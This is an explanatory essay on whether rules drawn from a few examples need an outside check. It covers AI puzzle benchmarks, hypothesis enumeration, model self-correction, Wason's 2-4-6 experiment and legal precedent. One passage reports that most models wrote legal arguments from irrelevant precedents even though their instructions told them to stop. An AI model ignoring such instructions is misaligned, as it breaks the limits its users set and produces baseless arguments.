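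In a 2024 contest, a program had to solve more than 85 per cent of 100 unpublished puzzles to win the grand prize. The best program solved about 54 per cent. Chollet and colleagues then tested an early version of OpenAI's o3, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, on a different set of 100 puzzles. It solved 76 per cent, and 88 per cent when it used more computation. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, came out in 2025. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contest, verified a best score on it of 3.0 per cent in May 2025 and 92.5 per cent in July 2026.

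Guessing wouldn't complete whole grids at that rate, so these models must be finding rules that work on new inputs. But the scores don't show whether those are the intended rules.

### The rules behind the right answers

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) for the rule as well as the answer. The 480 tasks came from ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles built around 16 ideas, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". The researchers read the rules and sorted them into three kinds. An intended rule captures the idea behind the puzzle, an unintended rule works on all the examples but misses the idea, and an incorrect rule fails on the examples.

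In one puzzle, each grid contains several objects, and the solver should delete the highest and the lowest. Here is one answer of each kind:

| Solver | Rule, in brief | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| A person | "remove the top object and the bottom object only" | intended |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | sort the shapes by size, then by colour number, and delete the first two | unintended |
| o3 | "Remove all smallest objects" | incorrect |

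Gemini's rule depends on which digit stands for which colour, an arbitrary choice. It fitted every example but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. In another puzzle, a rule that also depended on the digits happened to give the right answer. The task was to return the colour in the middle of a row, but Claude Sonnet 4 took the least frequent numbers and returned the second smallest. For a row coloured 2, 5, 8, both rules give 5. For 5, 2, 8, the intended answer is 2, but Claude's rule still gives 5.

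The next table shows results for models that received the grids as text and could write and run short programs. The human results come from an earlier study in which people saw the grids as pictures. The last four columns divide up the correct answers.

| Solver | Answers correct | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
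| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

o3 gave slightly more correct answers than people did, but about 27 per cent of its correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 per cent for people. The human figure is uncertain because nearly 19 per cent of people's correct answers came with no rule or with one too unclear to classify. The figure would be about 9 per cent if those answers divided in the same way as the rest, and about 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's, if none of them reflected the intended rule. The higher figure seems unlikely, since at least one person stated the intended rule for 476 of the 480 tasks, but the true gap could be considerably smaller than 20 points.

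A model might also state one rule and use another. Beger and colleagues checked this by comparing each stated rule with the grid the model produced, and the two matched in over 90 per cent of cases, whether or not the answer was right. Classifying the rules took some judgment. When four people independently classified 192 of them, pairs agreed about 85 per cent of the time on average. The models' rules also varied between attempts. On 48 tasks that every model tried three times, a model's three rules fell into the same category only a little more than half the time.

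When the grids were shown as pictures instead of digits, the models did far worse, but they stated the intended rule more often than they gave the correct answer. The intended rule appeared in 40.0 per cent of o3's responses, though only 29.2 per cent of its answers were correct. For Gemini the figures were 23.5 and 5.8 per cent, and for Claude 14.4 and 6.9 per cent. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place. Judging the models only by their answers would therefore overestimate how often they found the intended rule from text and underestimate how often they found it from pictures.

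All three models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since appeared. A higher score on new grids should rule out more unintended rules, because many of them fail on those grids. But it can't rule out unintended rules that also give the right answers.

### Is an unintended rule a mistake?

Gemini's sorting rule is one of several that fit all the examples, so the examples can't show that it is wrong. Beger and colleagues accept this and don't call such rules incorrect. Relying on the order of the digits was also somewhat reasonable, since digits normally have an order. The people in the study saw colours instead of digits, so they couldn't have used the same rule. They might have done so if they had seen digits, but nobody has tested that.

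On the other hand, the solver's job is to complete the next grid, and the choice of rule affects how often that succeeds. The percentages that Beger and colleagues report for o3 imply these counts for the 480 text tasks, leaving out three rules they couldn't classify:

| o3's stated rule | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 264 | 11 | 96% |
| Unintended | 76 | 61 | 55% |
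| Incorrect | 23 | 42 | 35% |

A rule that fitted all the examples but was not the intended one gave a wrong answer almost half the time. This doesn't refute the objection, because the answer key was based on the intended rule, and Gemini's answers would have been correct under a key based on its own rule. But someone who gives a model a few examples of how to sort their letters also wants it to follow the rule they had in mind. The objection is much stronger when nobody chose the examples to express a rule. In a set of protein sequences, for instance, a pattern that no person would think of may be what a biologist needs.

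Some differences between stated rules are harmless. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A2RBench*, discuss a puzzle in which [1, 2] becomes [2, 4] and [3, 4] becomes [6, 8]. One solver might say "double each number" and another "double the first number, then double the second". Ma and colleagues rank the second answer lower because it is too specific, but both rules give the same result for every possible pair. The difference matters only if a list of three might come up.

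Ma and colleagues also generated 1,054 puzzles automatically, and the best model they tried, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 40.9 per cent. On a smaller subset, the top model solved 39.8 per cent and people solved 68.5 per cent. To check each puzzle, the researchers ran a second program that reversed the rule and recovered the original input. This guarantees that the rule gives each input one definite answer, but the examples may still fit more than one rule, so a model marked wrong may have found another rule that fits them.

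Replacing the digits tests more directly whether a model relies on them, because a rule about objects should still work after the change, while a rule about the order of numbers should not. In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues substituted punctuation marks and other symbols for the ten digits and ran GPT-5.2 twice on ARC's public puzzles. Its scores fell from 77.2 and 80.8 per cent to 63.2 and 67.1 per cent on the original set, and from about 23 per cent to 16.8 and 13.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Beger and colleagues suspect that training on ARC puzzles has fitted the model to the usual digits. Part of the drop could also come from strings of punctuation being harder for a language model to process.

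The effect varies a great deal between models. When Ma and colleagues replaced familiar symbols in their own puzzles, GPT-5's score fell from 41.3 to 23.6 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell only from 34.2 to 32.5 per cent. Some models are therefore more inclined than others to rely on the order of the digits. Even GPT-5.2 kept more than four-fifths of its score on the original ARC puzzles, so it can't have been relying on the digits for most of the puzzles it solved.

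### Listing every hypothesis that fits

A solver who noticed that the middle colour was also the second smallest number could give both rules and say that the examples fit both. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find all the hypotheses that fit a set of observations. In one task, the model gets a top view of a board that shows which squares have blocks on them. If three squares are occupied and each stack can be one, two or three blocks high, 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 arrangements fit the view. In the other tasks, the model has to find causal networks that would explain experimental results, or logical formulas that would explain how a trait is inherited.

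The researchers usually asked the model for as many proposals as there were hypotheses to find. They measured validity, the share of proposals that fit the observations, and recovery, the share of all fitting hypotheses that the model found. The table gives recovery for three of the stronger models.

| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, 27 hypotheses | 98.8% | 95.1% | 99.8% |
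| Blocks, 125 hypotheses | 75.2% | 64.8% | 79.2% |
| Causal networks, 160 hypotheses | 71.2% | 72.4% | 57.7% |
| Logical formulas, hardest level | 48.0% | 47.4% | 36.5% |

In the second and third rows, every proposal fitted the observations, so the models fell short only because they repeated themselves. In the formula task, many proposals didn't fit or broke the instructions, and GPT-5's validity was 65.1 per cent.

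Chen and colleagues explain how a model can be right every time and still miss most of the possibilities. If M hypotheses fit, and the model proposes the i-th with probability pᵢ each time, then after N independent proposals its expected recovery is

(1/M) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ]

Suppose a model gives three of the 27 block arrangements a probability of 30 per cent each and divides the remaining 10 per cent equally among the other 24. After 27 proposals, it will almost certainly have produced those three, but on average only about 2.6 of the others. It will have recovered about a fifth of the arrangements, even though all its proposals were valid.

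A model that picked uniformly at random would find about 63 per cent of 125 arrangements in 125 attempts. GPT-5 and Grok-4 did better than that, and Gemini did about as well. But random picking is a low standard here, because the procedure gave the models their earlier proposals, and a person with a pencil could avoid repeats by working through the heights in order.

The models also tended to propose simple hypotheses. In one comparison on the formula task, none of the seven models found any valid formula with more than three logical operations. When the researchers specified how many operations each proposal should have, four models found some of these formulas, and the best found 17.2 per cent. GPT-5 found a smaller share of the valid formulas overall, because it found fewer of the simple ones. Asking for three times as many proposals didn't reliably help either. ARC rewards a bias towards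 simplicity, which is sensible when a solver must give one answer, but the same bias is a weakness when a scientist wants to know which explanations an experiment has not ruled out.

### Settling on one reading

Chen and colleagues told their models to look for alternatives, but someone who asks for a computer program usually wants just one and may not realise that the request is ambiguous. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, studied what coding models do with such requests. One standard exercise is to write a function that finds the maximum value in a list of mixed types, such as whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that returned the largest number of any kind, but the exercise's tests required the largest whole number, a restriction the description didn't mention.

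The researchers used versions of 378 beginners' programming exercises from the MBPP collection that had been rewritten to be ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B for ten programs each per exercise, then ran the programs on the same inputs. If a model were uncertain about the request, some of its programs should behave differently from the others. But on 50 to 73 per cent of the rewritten exercises, depending on the model and the type of rewriting, all ten behaved identically.

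A model that gives ten identical results may still sometimes choose another reading. If it does so 10 per cent of the time, the chance that ten attempts all miss that reading is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. With 25 attempts, the share of exercises that produced only one reading fell to between 24 and 62 per cent. Richter and Papadakis calculate that about 300 agreeing programs are needed to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the chance of a different reading is below 1 per cent.

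Settling on one reading is not wrong, since a competent programmer would often do the same and the most likely reading may be the right one. But in 23 to 55 per cent of the rewritten exercises, all ten programs followed the same reading and none passed the tests, compared with about 10 per cent of the original exercises. Some methods for catching misunderstandings ask the user a question only when a model's programs disagree, so they would miss all of these failures. In a simulation of such a method, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate on the ambiguous exercises rose from 36.4 to 51.3 per cent, still below the roughly 76 per cent it achieved on the originals.

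These exercises used verbal descriptions rather than worked examples, so the result applies to puzzles only by analogy. Some evidence suggests that examples help. In two other collections, the rewritten descriptions still included sample inputs and outputs, and performance fell much less. Claude's chance of producing at least one correct program in ten attempts fell by 33.4 percentage points on the ambiguous MBPP exercises but by only 2.7 points in one of those collections. The exercises also differed in other ways, so the samples may not explain the whole difference.

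### When the examples determine the rule

In most of these tests, a model that misses the intended rule may have found another rule that fits the examples. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out that explanation with Hero's Journey, a text adventure in which the model reads accounts of earlier adventures and must then succeed in a new one. The weapon needed to defeat a guardian depends on the guardian's class and role, but the game never explains how.

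In one version, a guardian's class determines the size of the weapon that defeats it, and its role determines the weapon's colour. Suppose the accounts described only a guardian who was a ranger and prophet, defeated with a large red weapon, and one who was a captain and chirurgeon, defeated with a short purple one. The player couldn't tell whether "large" went with rangers or with prophets. The game therefore includes examples in which only the class or only the role changes. With three classes and three roles, the accounts cover six of the nine combinations, and the model must defeat guardians with the other three. Only one rule of the kind the game uses fits the accounts, although a rule with an arbitrary exception for one of those three combinations would also fit.

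In three other versions, the rule adds two numbers, varies by class, or makes an exception for one role. Four more tasks have the same structures, but the hidden rule changes the procedure. For example, some guardians require a ritual before the player buys the weapon, and others require a potion afterwards.

Zheng and colleagues scored both the model's actions and its statement of the rule from 0 to 1. The action score, or efficiency, depends on how many attempts the model needs. If there are n possible choices and it succeeds on attempt t, it scores (n/t − 1)/(n − 1). With five possible weapons, it scores 1 for succeeding on the first attempt, 0.375 on the second and 0 on the fifth, since anyone could succeed by the fifth attempt without knowing the rule. The table averages the four tasks of each type.

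| Player | Weapon tasks: acting | Weapon tasks: stating the rule | Procedure tasks: acting | Procedure tasks: stating the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| People | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The two strongest models chose weapons about as efficiently as people but were much worse at stating the rule. On procedures, they did worse than people on both measures. The human scores are only a rough guide, because seven people took part and each tried one version of each task. The models were not the most capable available in 2026, and the researchers limited the length of their replies, which may have hurt models that do better when they write out more of their reasoning.

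Some of the models' success seems to have come from copying. In the version where different classes follow different rules, the two models studied more closely did best when there were too few accounts to determine the rule, and got worse as more were added. Their scores followed the chance of succeeding by picking one of the weapons already mentioned. Copying works quite well with few accounts because there are few weapons to pick from.

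Other failures came after the model had found the answer. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.27 higher on the procedure tasks when it could state the correct steps instead of carrying them out. As with ARC-style grids shown as pictures, a low score for carrying out the steps is poor evidence that a model missed the rule.

### Comparing precedents

Past court decisions are harder examples to learn from, because no helpful teacher chose them. Li Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, tested how well models compare a precedent with a new case. They described each case by its legal factors, much as Horty does. The models had three tasks, which were to find the distinctions between the two cases, work out how a distinction bears on the broader issues in the dispute, and decide which distinctions are significant.

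The hat and coat cases show why the third task is harder. Only the hat's owner left a ticket lying about, so the ticket is a distinction between the cases. It matters because it suggests the owner was careless. But if the coat's owner had been careless in some other way and still won, the ticket would be a much weaker reason to decide the hat case differently. To judge the distinction, a lawyer has to look for other facts that support the same broader point.

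The models were accurate on the first task, but scored about 65 to 92 per cent on the second and about 11 to 34 per cent on the third. They also tended to use more computation on questions they got wrong, perhaps because those questions were harder. The correct answers followed from the listed factors by fixed rules, so the tasks tested whether the models could apply a method that lawyers had already worked out. The results don't show how well a model would find the ratio of *Donoghue v Stevenson* from the judgments themselves, where it would first have to decide which facts count as factors and how broadly to describe them.

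Another 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, asked eight models to write short legal arguments from precedents. When the cases supported an argument, the models avoided inventing factors more than 90 per cent of the time, though they often left out relevant ones. In a further test, the precedents shared no factors with the new case. Most models wrote an argument anyway, even though the instructions told them to stop if that happened.

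## Does a principle drawn from a few examples need an outside check?

The researchers who gave models irrelevant precedents knew that the resulting arguments were baseless because they had built the cases themselves. Someone who draws a principle from a few examples usually has no known answer to compare it with. They can look for an outside check by testing the principle against something other than the examples and the judgment that produced it. How much they need one depends partly on how well people find their own mistakes, and Wason designed his 2, 4, 6 experiment to test this.

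### Twenty-nine students

Wason tested 29 psychology students individually. Starting from 2, 4, 6, they wrote down more triples, each with a reason for choosing it, and he told them whether each one conformed to his rule. If they announced a wrong rule, he said so and they continued for up to 45 minutes.

On their first attempt, six students announced the right rule, which was any rising numbers. Another 22 announced a wrong rule, most often numbers rising by two, and one never announced any. On average, the students who were right had tried eight triples before announcing a rule, and those who were wrong had tried fewer than four.

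They also tried different kinds of triple. One successful student started with even numbers rising in equal steps, but went on to 6, 4, 2, which didn't conform, and later to 8, 54, 98 and 1, 17, 23, which did. Another student tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5. All four conformed, and she announced that each number is two more than the one before. Testing more triples like these couldn't have revealed her mistake, because the actual rule was only that the numbers rise, and every triple that rises by two fits it.

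Being told she was wrong didn't help her much at first. She next announced that the middle number is the average of the other two, then that neighbouring numbers always differ by the same amount, and then that one always adds the same number. These are nearly the same rule, and she found the right one only on her fifth attempt. Some other students recovered faster. Of the 13 who announced exactly one wrong rule, ten got it right the next time and three made no further announcement.

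Wason remarked that "in real life there is no authority to pronounce judgement on inferences". In his experiment, students were told whether the rule they announced was right, and without that check 22 of them would have left with a wrong rule. They could already ask whether any triple of numbers fit the rule, but before their first announcement, 15 of the 22 never tried one that went against any of the reasons they had written down.

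### Positive and negative tests

Many psychologists took such results as evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek support for what one already believes. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that trying cases that fit a guess is different from protecting the guess from refutation. They distinguished positive tests, which use cases that should follow the true rule if the guess is right, from negative tests, which use cases that shouldn't. Either kind can refute a guess, depending on how the guess relates to the true rule.

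If the guess is "numbers rising by two", then 6-8-10 and 1-3-5 should fit the rule, while 2-4-7 and 4-6-2 should not.

| True rule | 6, 8, 10 | 1, 3, 5 | 2, 4, 7 | 4, 6, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rising numbers | yes | yes | yes (refutes the guess) | no |
| Consecutive even numbers, rising | yes | no (refutes the guess) | no | no |
| Any three even numbers | yes | no (refutes the guess) | no | yes (refutes the guess) |
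| Numbers rising by two | yes | yes | no | no |

The first row shows Wason's task, where the guess is narrower than the true rule. Every positive test gets a yes, so only a triple that doesn't fit the guess can show that the guess is wrong. In the second row the guess is too wide, and only a positive test can show the error. The triple 6, 8, 10 fits all four rules, so it can't help decide between them. A check has to use a case on which the rival rules disagree.

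People usually don't know which row they are in. Klayman and Ha showed that positive tests are often the better bet. Let t be the share of all cases that fit the true rule, and suppose the guess covers about the same share. Then

(chance that a positive test refutes the guess) / (chance that a negative test does) = (1 − t) / t

If fewer than half of all cases fit the true rule, positive tests, which check cases that fit the guess, are more likely than other tests to refute a wrong guess. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of 100,000 have a disease, and 1,000 people fit a doctor's theory of who has it, but only 500 of them are ill. If the doctor examines someone who fits the theory, there is a 50 per cent chance that the person is healthy, which would refute the theory. If the doctor examines someone who doesn't fit it, the chance that the person is ill, which would also refute the theory, is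 500 in 99,000, or about 0.5 per cent.

Klayman and Ha thought most hypotheses outside the laboratory concern rare things like this. In Wason's task the guess was also far too narrow, since "even numbers rising by two" covers only three of the 120 rising triples counted earlier. The students' habit was therefore reasonable in general but unsuited to Wason's puzzle, which he had designed to make it fail.

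A change of wording can remove much of the difficulty. In 1980 Ryan Tweney and colleagues told people that every triple was either a DAX or a MED. The rule to be found was that DAX triples were the rising ones. People made even fewer negative tests than usual, but they looked for a rule for each word and did much better. A triple that someone tries as an example of MED lies outside their guess about DAX, so it serves as a negative test of that guess.

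### Language models and narrow guesses

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) turned Wason's puzzle into a word game for language models. The player sees three items from a narrow category, such as a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsier, which are all vertebrates. The hidden rule is wider, in this case "animal". On each turn the player states a hypothesis, proposes three more items and learns whether they fit the rule. It can also guess the rule. The game lasts up to 20 turns, and a wrong guess doesn't end it.

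Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat found the most rules, 75 per cent. Among instruction-tuned models, which answer without reasoning at length first, DeepSeek-V3.1 found the most, 41 per cent. Models that made a larger share of positive tests found fewer rules (rank correlation −0.78). Positive tests made up 27 per cent of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with 66 to 82 per cent for the instruction-tuned models.

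The same pattern appeared across the 1,200 individual games when Bertolazzi and colleagues allowed for differences between models. This makes it less likely that the correlation across the 12 models arose only because more capable models both test more widely and guess better. It doesn't show that negative tests are better in general, because the games start with examples from a narrow category, so most of the models' hypotheses were too narrow. Bertolazzi and colleagues accept Klayman and Ha's point that other situations favour positive tests.

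Some failures had little to do with the choice of test. In 92 per cent of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it proposed at least one rule about the words themselves, such as which letter they start with. A test can refute such a rule, but the player still has to think of the right kind.

### What a clean record is worth

A learner who can't think of a rival rule can still try the guess on fresh cases drawn at random. If the rule is wrong on a share p of cases, the chance that it makes no mistake in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest error rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5 per cent of the time is

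p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Fresh cases, all correct | Error rate may still be (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A rule that fails on a quarter of cases would still give ten correct answers in a row about one time in 18, so such a run is weaker support than it feels. For longer records, 3/n is a good approximation to the figure in the table.

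The calculation assumes that the learner settled on the rule before seeing the fresh cases. Suppose someone tries 20 rules on the same ten cases and keeps one that passes. If each rule is wrong on 26 per cent of cases and their passes are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The cases must also come from the same mix that the rule will be used on, so thirty correct decisions about hotels are weak evidence that a rule will work for restaurants.

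Random cases are an inefficient way to test a rule against an alternative that someone has already thought of. The guess "even numbers rising by two" would survive ten random triples about 29 per cent of the time, whereas testing 1, 2, 3 would refute it at once. But a person would have to suspect that the rule might be wider to choose that triple. Random cases can expose a mistake that nobody suspected.

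### Running a rule as a program

A computer can remove one source of error, which is misjudging whether a rule fits the examples. Wang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Hypothesis Search*, tried this on 100 ARC grid puzzles with GPT-4:

1. GPT-4 proposed 64 rules in words for each puzzle, then condensed them into eight.
2. It wrote eight Python programs for each of the eight rules.
3. A computer ran the programs on the puzzle's examples. If none reproduced them all, GPT-4 saw the errors and revised the programs, up to three times.
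4. A program that passed produced the answer for the new grid. If none passed, the one that got most examples right did.

GPT-4 solved 17 per cent of the ARC puzzles when it answered directly and 30 per cent when it turned a rule into a program and ran it. With a rule stated only in words, it solved 19 per cent, even when people had written the rule. Current models solve far more ARC puzzles, so the percentages are dated, but the comparison shows that most of the improvement depended on writing and running the program.

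Programs that reproduced every example almost always gave the right answer for the new grid too. This is surprising at first, because running a program on the given examples adds no new case, so it can't show which of the rules that fit them all is right. Such a test would have ruled out o3's rule "Remove all smallest objects", from the ConceptARC experiment, but not Gemini's rule about the order of the colour numbers.

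This is probably because each ARC example contains a lot of information, so a wrong rule will seldom reproduce several whole grids by chance. Three yes-or-no labels are much easier to match, since coin tosses would get all three right one time in eight. Matching the original examples is therefore good evidence for a rule when each example has a detailed result, but weak evidence when each has only a label.

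### Can a model check itself?

Asking a model to review its own answer would take less work than an outside check, but the model would have only the judgment that produced the answer. Most experiments on this kind of review concern answers to questions rather than rules drawn from examples, though the difficulty is similar.

Early results were poor. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its answers to school mathematics problems. Its score fell from 95.5 to 91.5 per cent after one review and 89.0 after two. When they used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right, the score rose to 97.5 per cent. Part of this difference is automatic, since a model that stops when it is right can't spoil a correct answer, but the unaided model couldn't tell when to stop.

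Results from 2026 are more mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 models with freely available parameters. A second pass lowered the score for 20 of 28 models on reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. Zhang's procedures differed between models, so the counts are only a rough guide, but the study includes a formula that explains much of the disagreement about self-correction. If a model is right on a share a of questions at first, corrects a share r of its wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones, then

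change in score = (1 − a) × r − a × s

| | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | Llama-3.1-70B, reading |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first (a) | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Wrong answers corrected (r) | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Right answers spoiled (s) | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Change in score | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

Both models corrected the same share of their mistakes. The larger one changed a far smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still fell because it had so few mistakes to correct. A review can therefore make an accurate model worse even if it helps a less accurate one.

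How well a model corrects its own answers also depends on the kind of question. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found that models improved most on logic puzzles whose solutions had to satisfy a long list of conditions at once. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 75.6 to 93.6 per cent, and it didn't change any correct answers to wrong ones. Solutions to these puzzles are hard to find but easy to verify, because the model can check the conditions one by one. On two other sets of questions, which vary more in how easily an answer can be checked, up to 13 per cent of a model's answers went from right to wrong.

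A model that reviews an induced rule can check whether the rule fits each example, but not whether it is the intended rule, because any rival rule that fits the examples would pass the same check. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, makes the related point that when a mistake comes from a gap in a model's knowledge, the model's own feedback can't supply the missing knowledge.

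Outside feedback has a better record than unaided review. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) lists comparisons in which models had a sound verifier or some stronger source of feedback, and the models beat their starting score in every one. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports large gains from unaided review, but also found that methods using outside sources gave steadier results.

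### Higher courts, later courts and parliaments

When a judge draws a rule from a precedent, the losing side may be able to appeal. The higher court doesn't have to accept the judge's reading, but it considers the same facts, so an appeal is like a second opinion. A later lawsuit can show that the rule gives an unacceptable result in a situation the first judge never considered.

The law limits how far courts may act on what they learn. A lower court that thinks a higher court's decision is wrong can distinguish it but can't end its authority by overruling it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most appeal courts can overrule their own decisions, but they normally need a stronger reason than thinking a decision mistaken, for instance that it was plainly wrong. The Encyclopedia points out that the common law could instead have let courts ignore wrong decisions, binding them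 only to decisions that settled a question to which the law gave no single answer.

A bad rule can last a long time. An old English doctrine protected employers from liability when one employee injured another. Lawyers usually trace it to an 1837 case in which an overloaded van gave way and hurt a butcher's employee. Parliament didn't abolish the doctrine until 1948.

Parliament's decision was a different kind of check from an appeal. A top court's ruling helps determine what the law is, but the rule it sets can still be a bad one. Legislators can ask whether employees ought to be able to sue without first asking what judges decided in 1837.

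### Other people's moral verdicts

A moral philosopher can test a principle on a new case, as Thomson's Loop case tests the means principle against the redirection principle. But the judgment about the new case comes from the same person whose earlier judgments suggested the principle. Reflective equilibrium can make that person's views consistent without revealing a prejudice that runs through all of them.

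Other people can check a principle against their own judgment. As with a series of court decisions, this helps most if their mistakes are independent. If each person independently has a 20 per cent chance of misjudging a case, the majority of a hundred people will almost never be wrong. But if a shared bias also has a 10 per cent chance of misleading everyone, the majority will be wrong at least one time in ten, however many people answer.

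Whom one asks therefore matters more than how many people one asks. Earlier cases influence people's verdicts on Loop, so a philosopher should ask some people who have heard neither the principle nor the other cases. Nye's aristocrat would learn little about whether beating peasants is wrong by polling other aristocrats. A peasant could disagree with him, but the aristocrat would still have to decide whether to listen.

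### Seeming right and being right

Wittgenstein gave a more basic reason for wanting an outside check. In *Philosophical Investigations* he imagines a person who writes "S" in a diary whenever a certain private sensation occurs. The diarist can judge whether today's sensation is the same as before only by whether it seems the same. Wittgenstein writes that here "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", so it makes no sense to speak of being right. He compares checking a memory against itself to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its report is true.

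A learner who asks only whether a rule still seems to fit is in a similar position. Something other than the learner's impression has to determine whether the rule is right. But this argument supports only the claim that an independent standard must exist, not that the learner must consult it. The student who announced "rising by two" was wrong before Wason told her so. Philosophers also disagree about whether the standard has to come from other people. A castaway who sorts berries into safe and poisonous, for example, can discover a mistake by falling ill.

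A. J. Ayer objected in 1954 that every check ends with something the checker simply recognises. If the diarist can't rely on recognising a sensation, he argued, it is unclear why anyone can rely on recognising the words in a timetable. Ayer was right that checking has to stop somewhere, but some stopping places are better than others, since two timetables from different printers are less likely to share a misprint than two copies of the same one.

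A related objection is that a check only supplies more examples, which also need interpreting. After Wason told them their rule was wrong, several students announced the same rule in different words, and he suggests that they mistook the new description for a new rule. Rivals like quus will also survive any check that anyone could make. The objection shows that no check can make a rule certain, but few people who want a check are asking for certainty, and each verdict can still eliminate ordinary rivals.

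A checker that makes the same mistakes as the learner is a more serious problem in practice. In the word game based on Wason's puzzle, each model also served as its own judge. A person who reviewed a sample of the judgments found that most models were right 85 to 95 per cent of the time. The errors had no clear effect on success, probably because the categories were simple. But if a model classed whales as fish, it would make the same error as player and as judge, and nothing in the game would reveal it.

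### When a check is worth making

In Norton's theory, a chemist who has measured one sample of bismuth gains little by measuring ten more, because background facts already exclude most rival rules. But chemists learned those facts by testing many substances, so the chemist with one sample is relying on earlier checks. A firm but untested belief, such as the conviction that ten unseen answers alternate, excludes just as many rivals but gives no such protection against error.

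A learner who knows the competing rules can estimate the benefit of another check. Suppose the learner thinks rule A is 90 per cent likely and rule B 10 per cent likely, and the two disagree on 5 per cent of cases. They would then disagree on about 50 of the next 1,000 cases, so a learner who follows A should expect 0.1 × 50 = 5 errors.

| Check made first | Expected errors in the next 1,000 cases |
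|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| Going through the original examples again | 5 |
| Asking someone who would favour A whichever rule is right | 5 |
| Ten random cases with reliable answers | 3 |
| One case on which A and B disagree, with a reliable answer | 0 |

Five errors matter far more in choosing doses of a drug than in sorting holiday photographs. If A and B differ only on cases that will never come up, even a perfect check is useless. The table also leaves out any rule the learner hasn't thought of, so a few random cases are still useful after one chosen case has settled the choice between the known rules.

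Sometimes, and often in ethics, no reliable answer is available. The learner can then limit the principle to cases where its plausible rivals agree with it. The means principle and the redirection principle conflict over Loop, but both forbid a surgeon from killing a healthy patient for the organs. A hospital can follow either principle in that case without knowing which is right.
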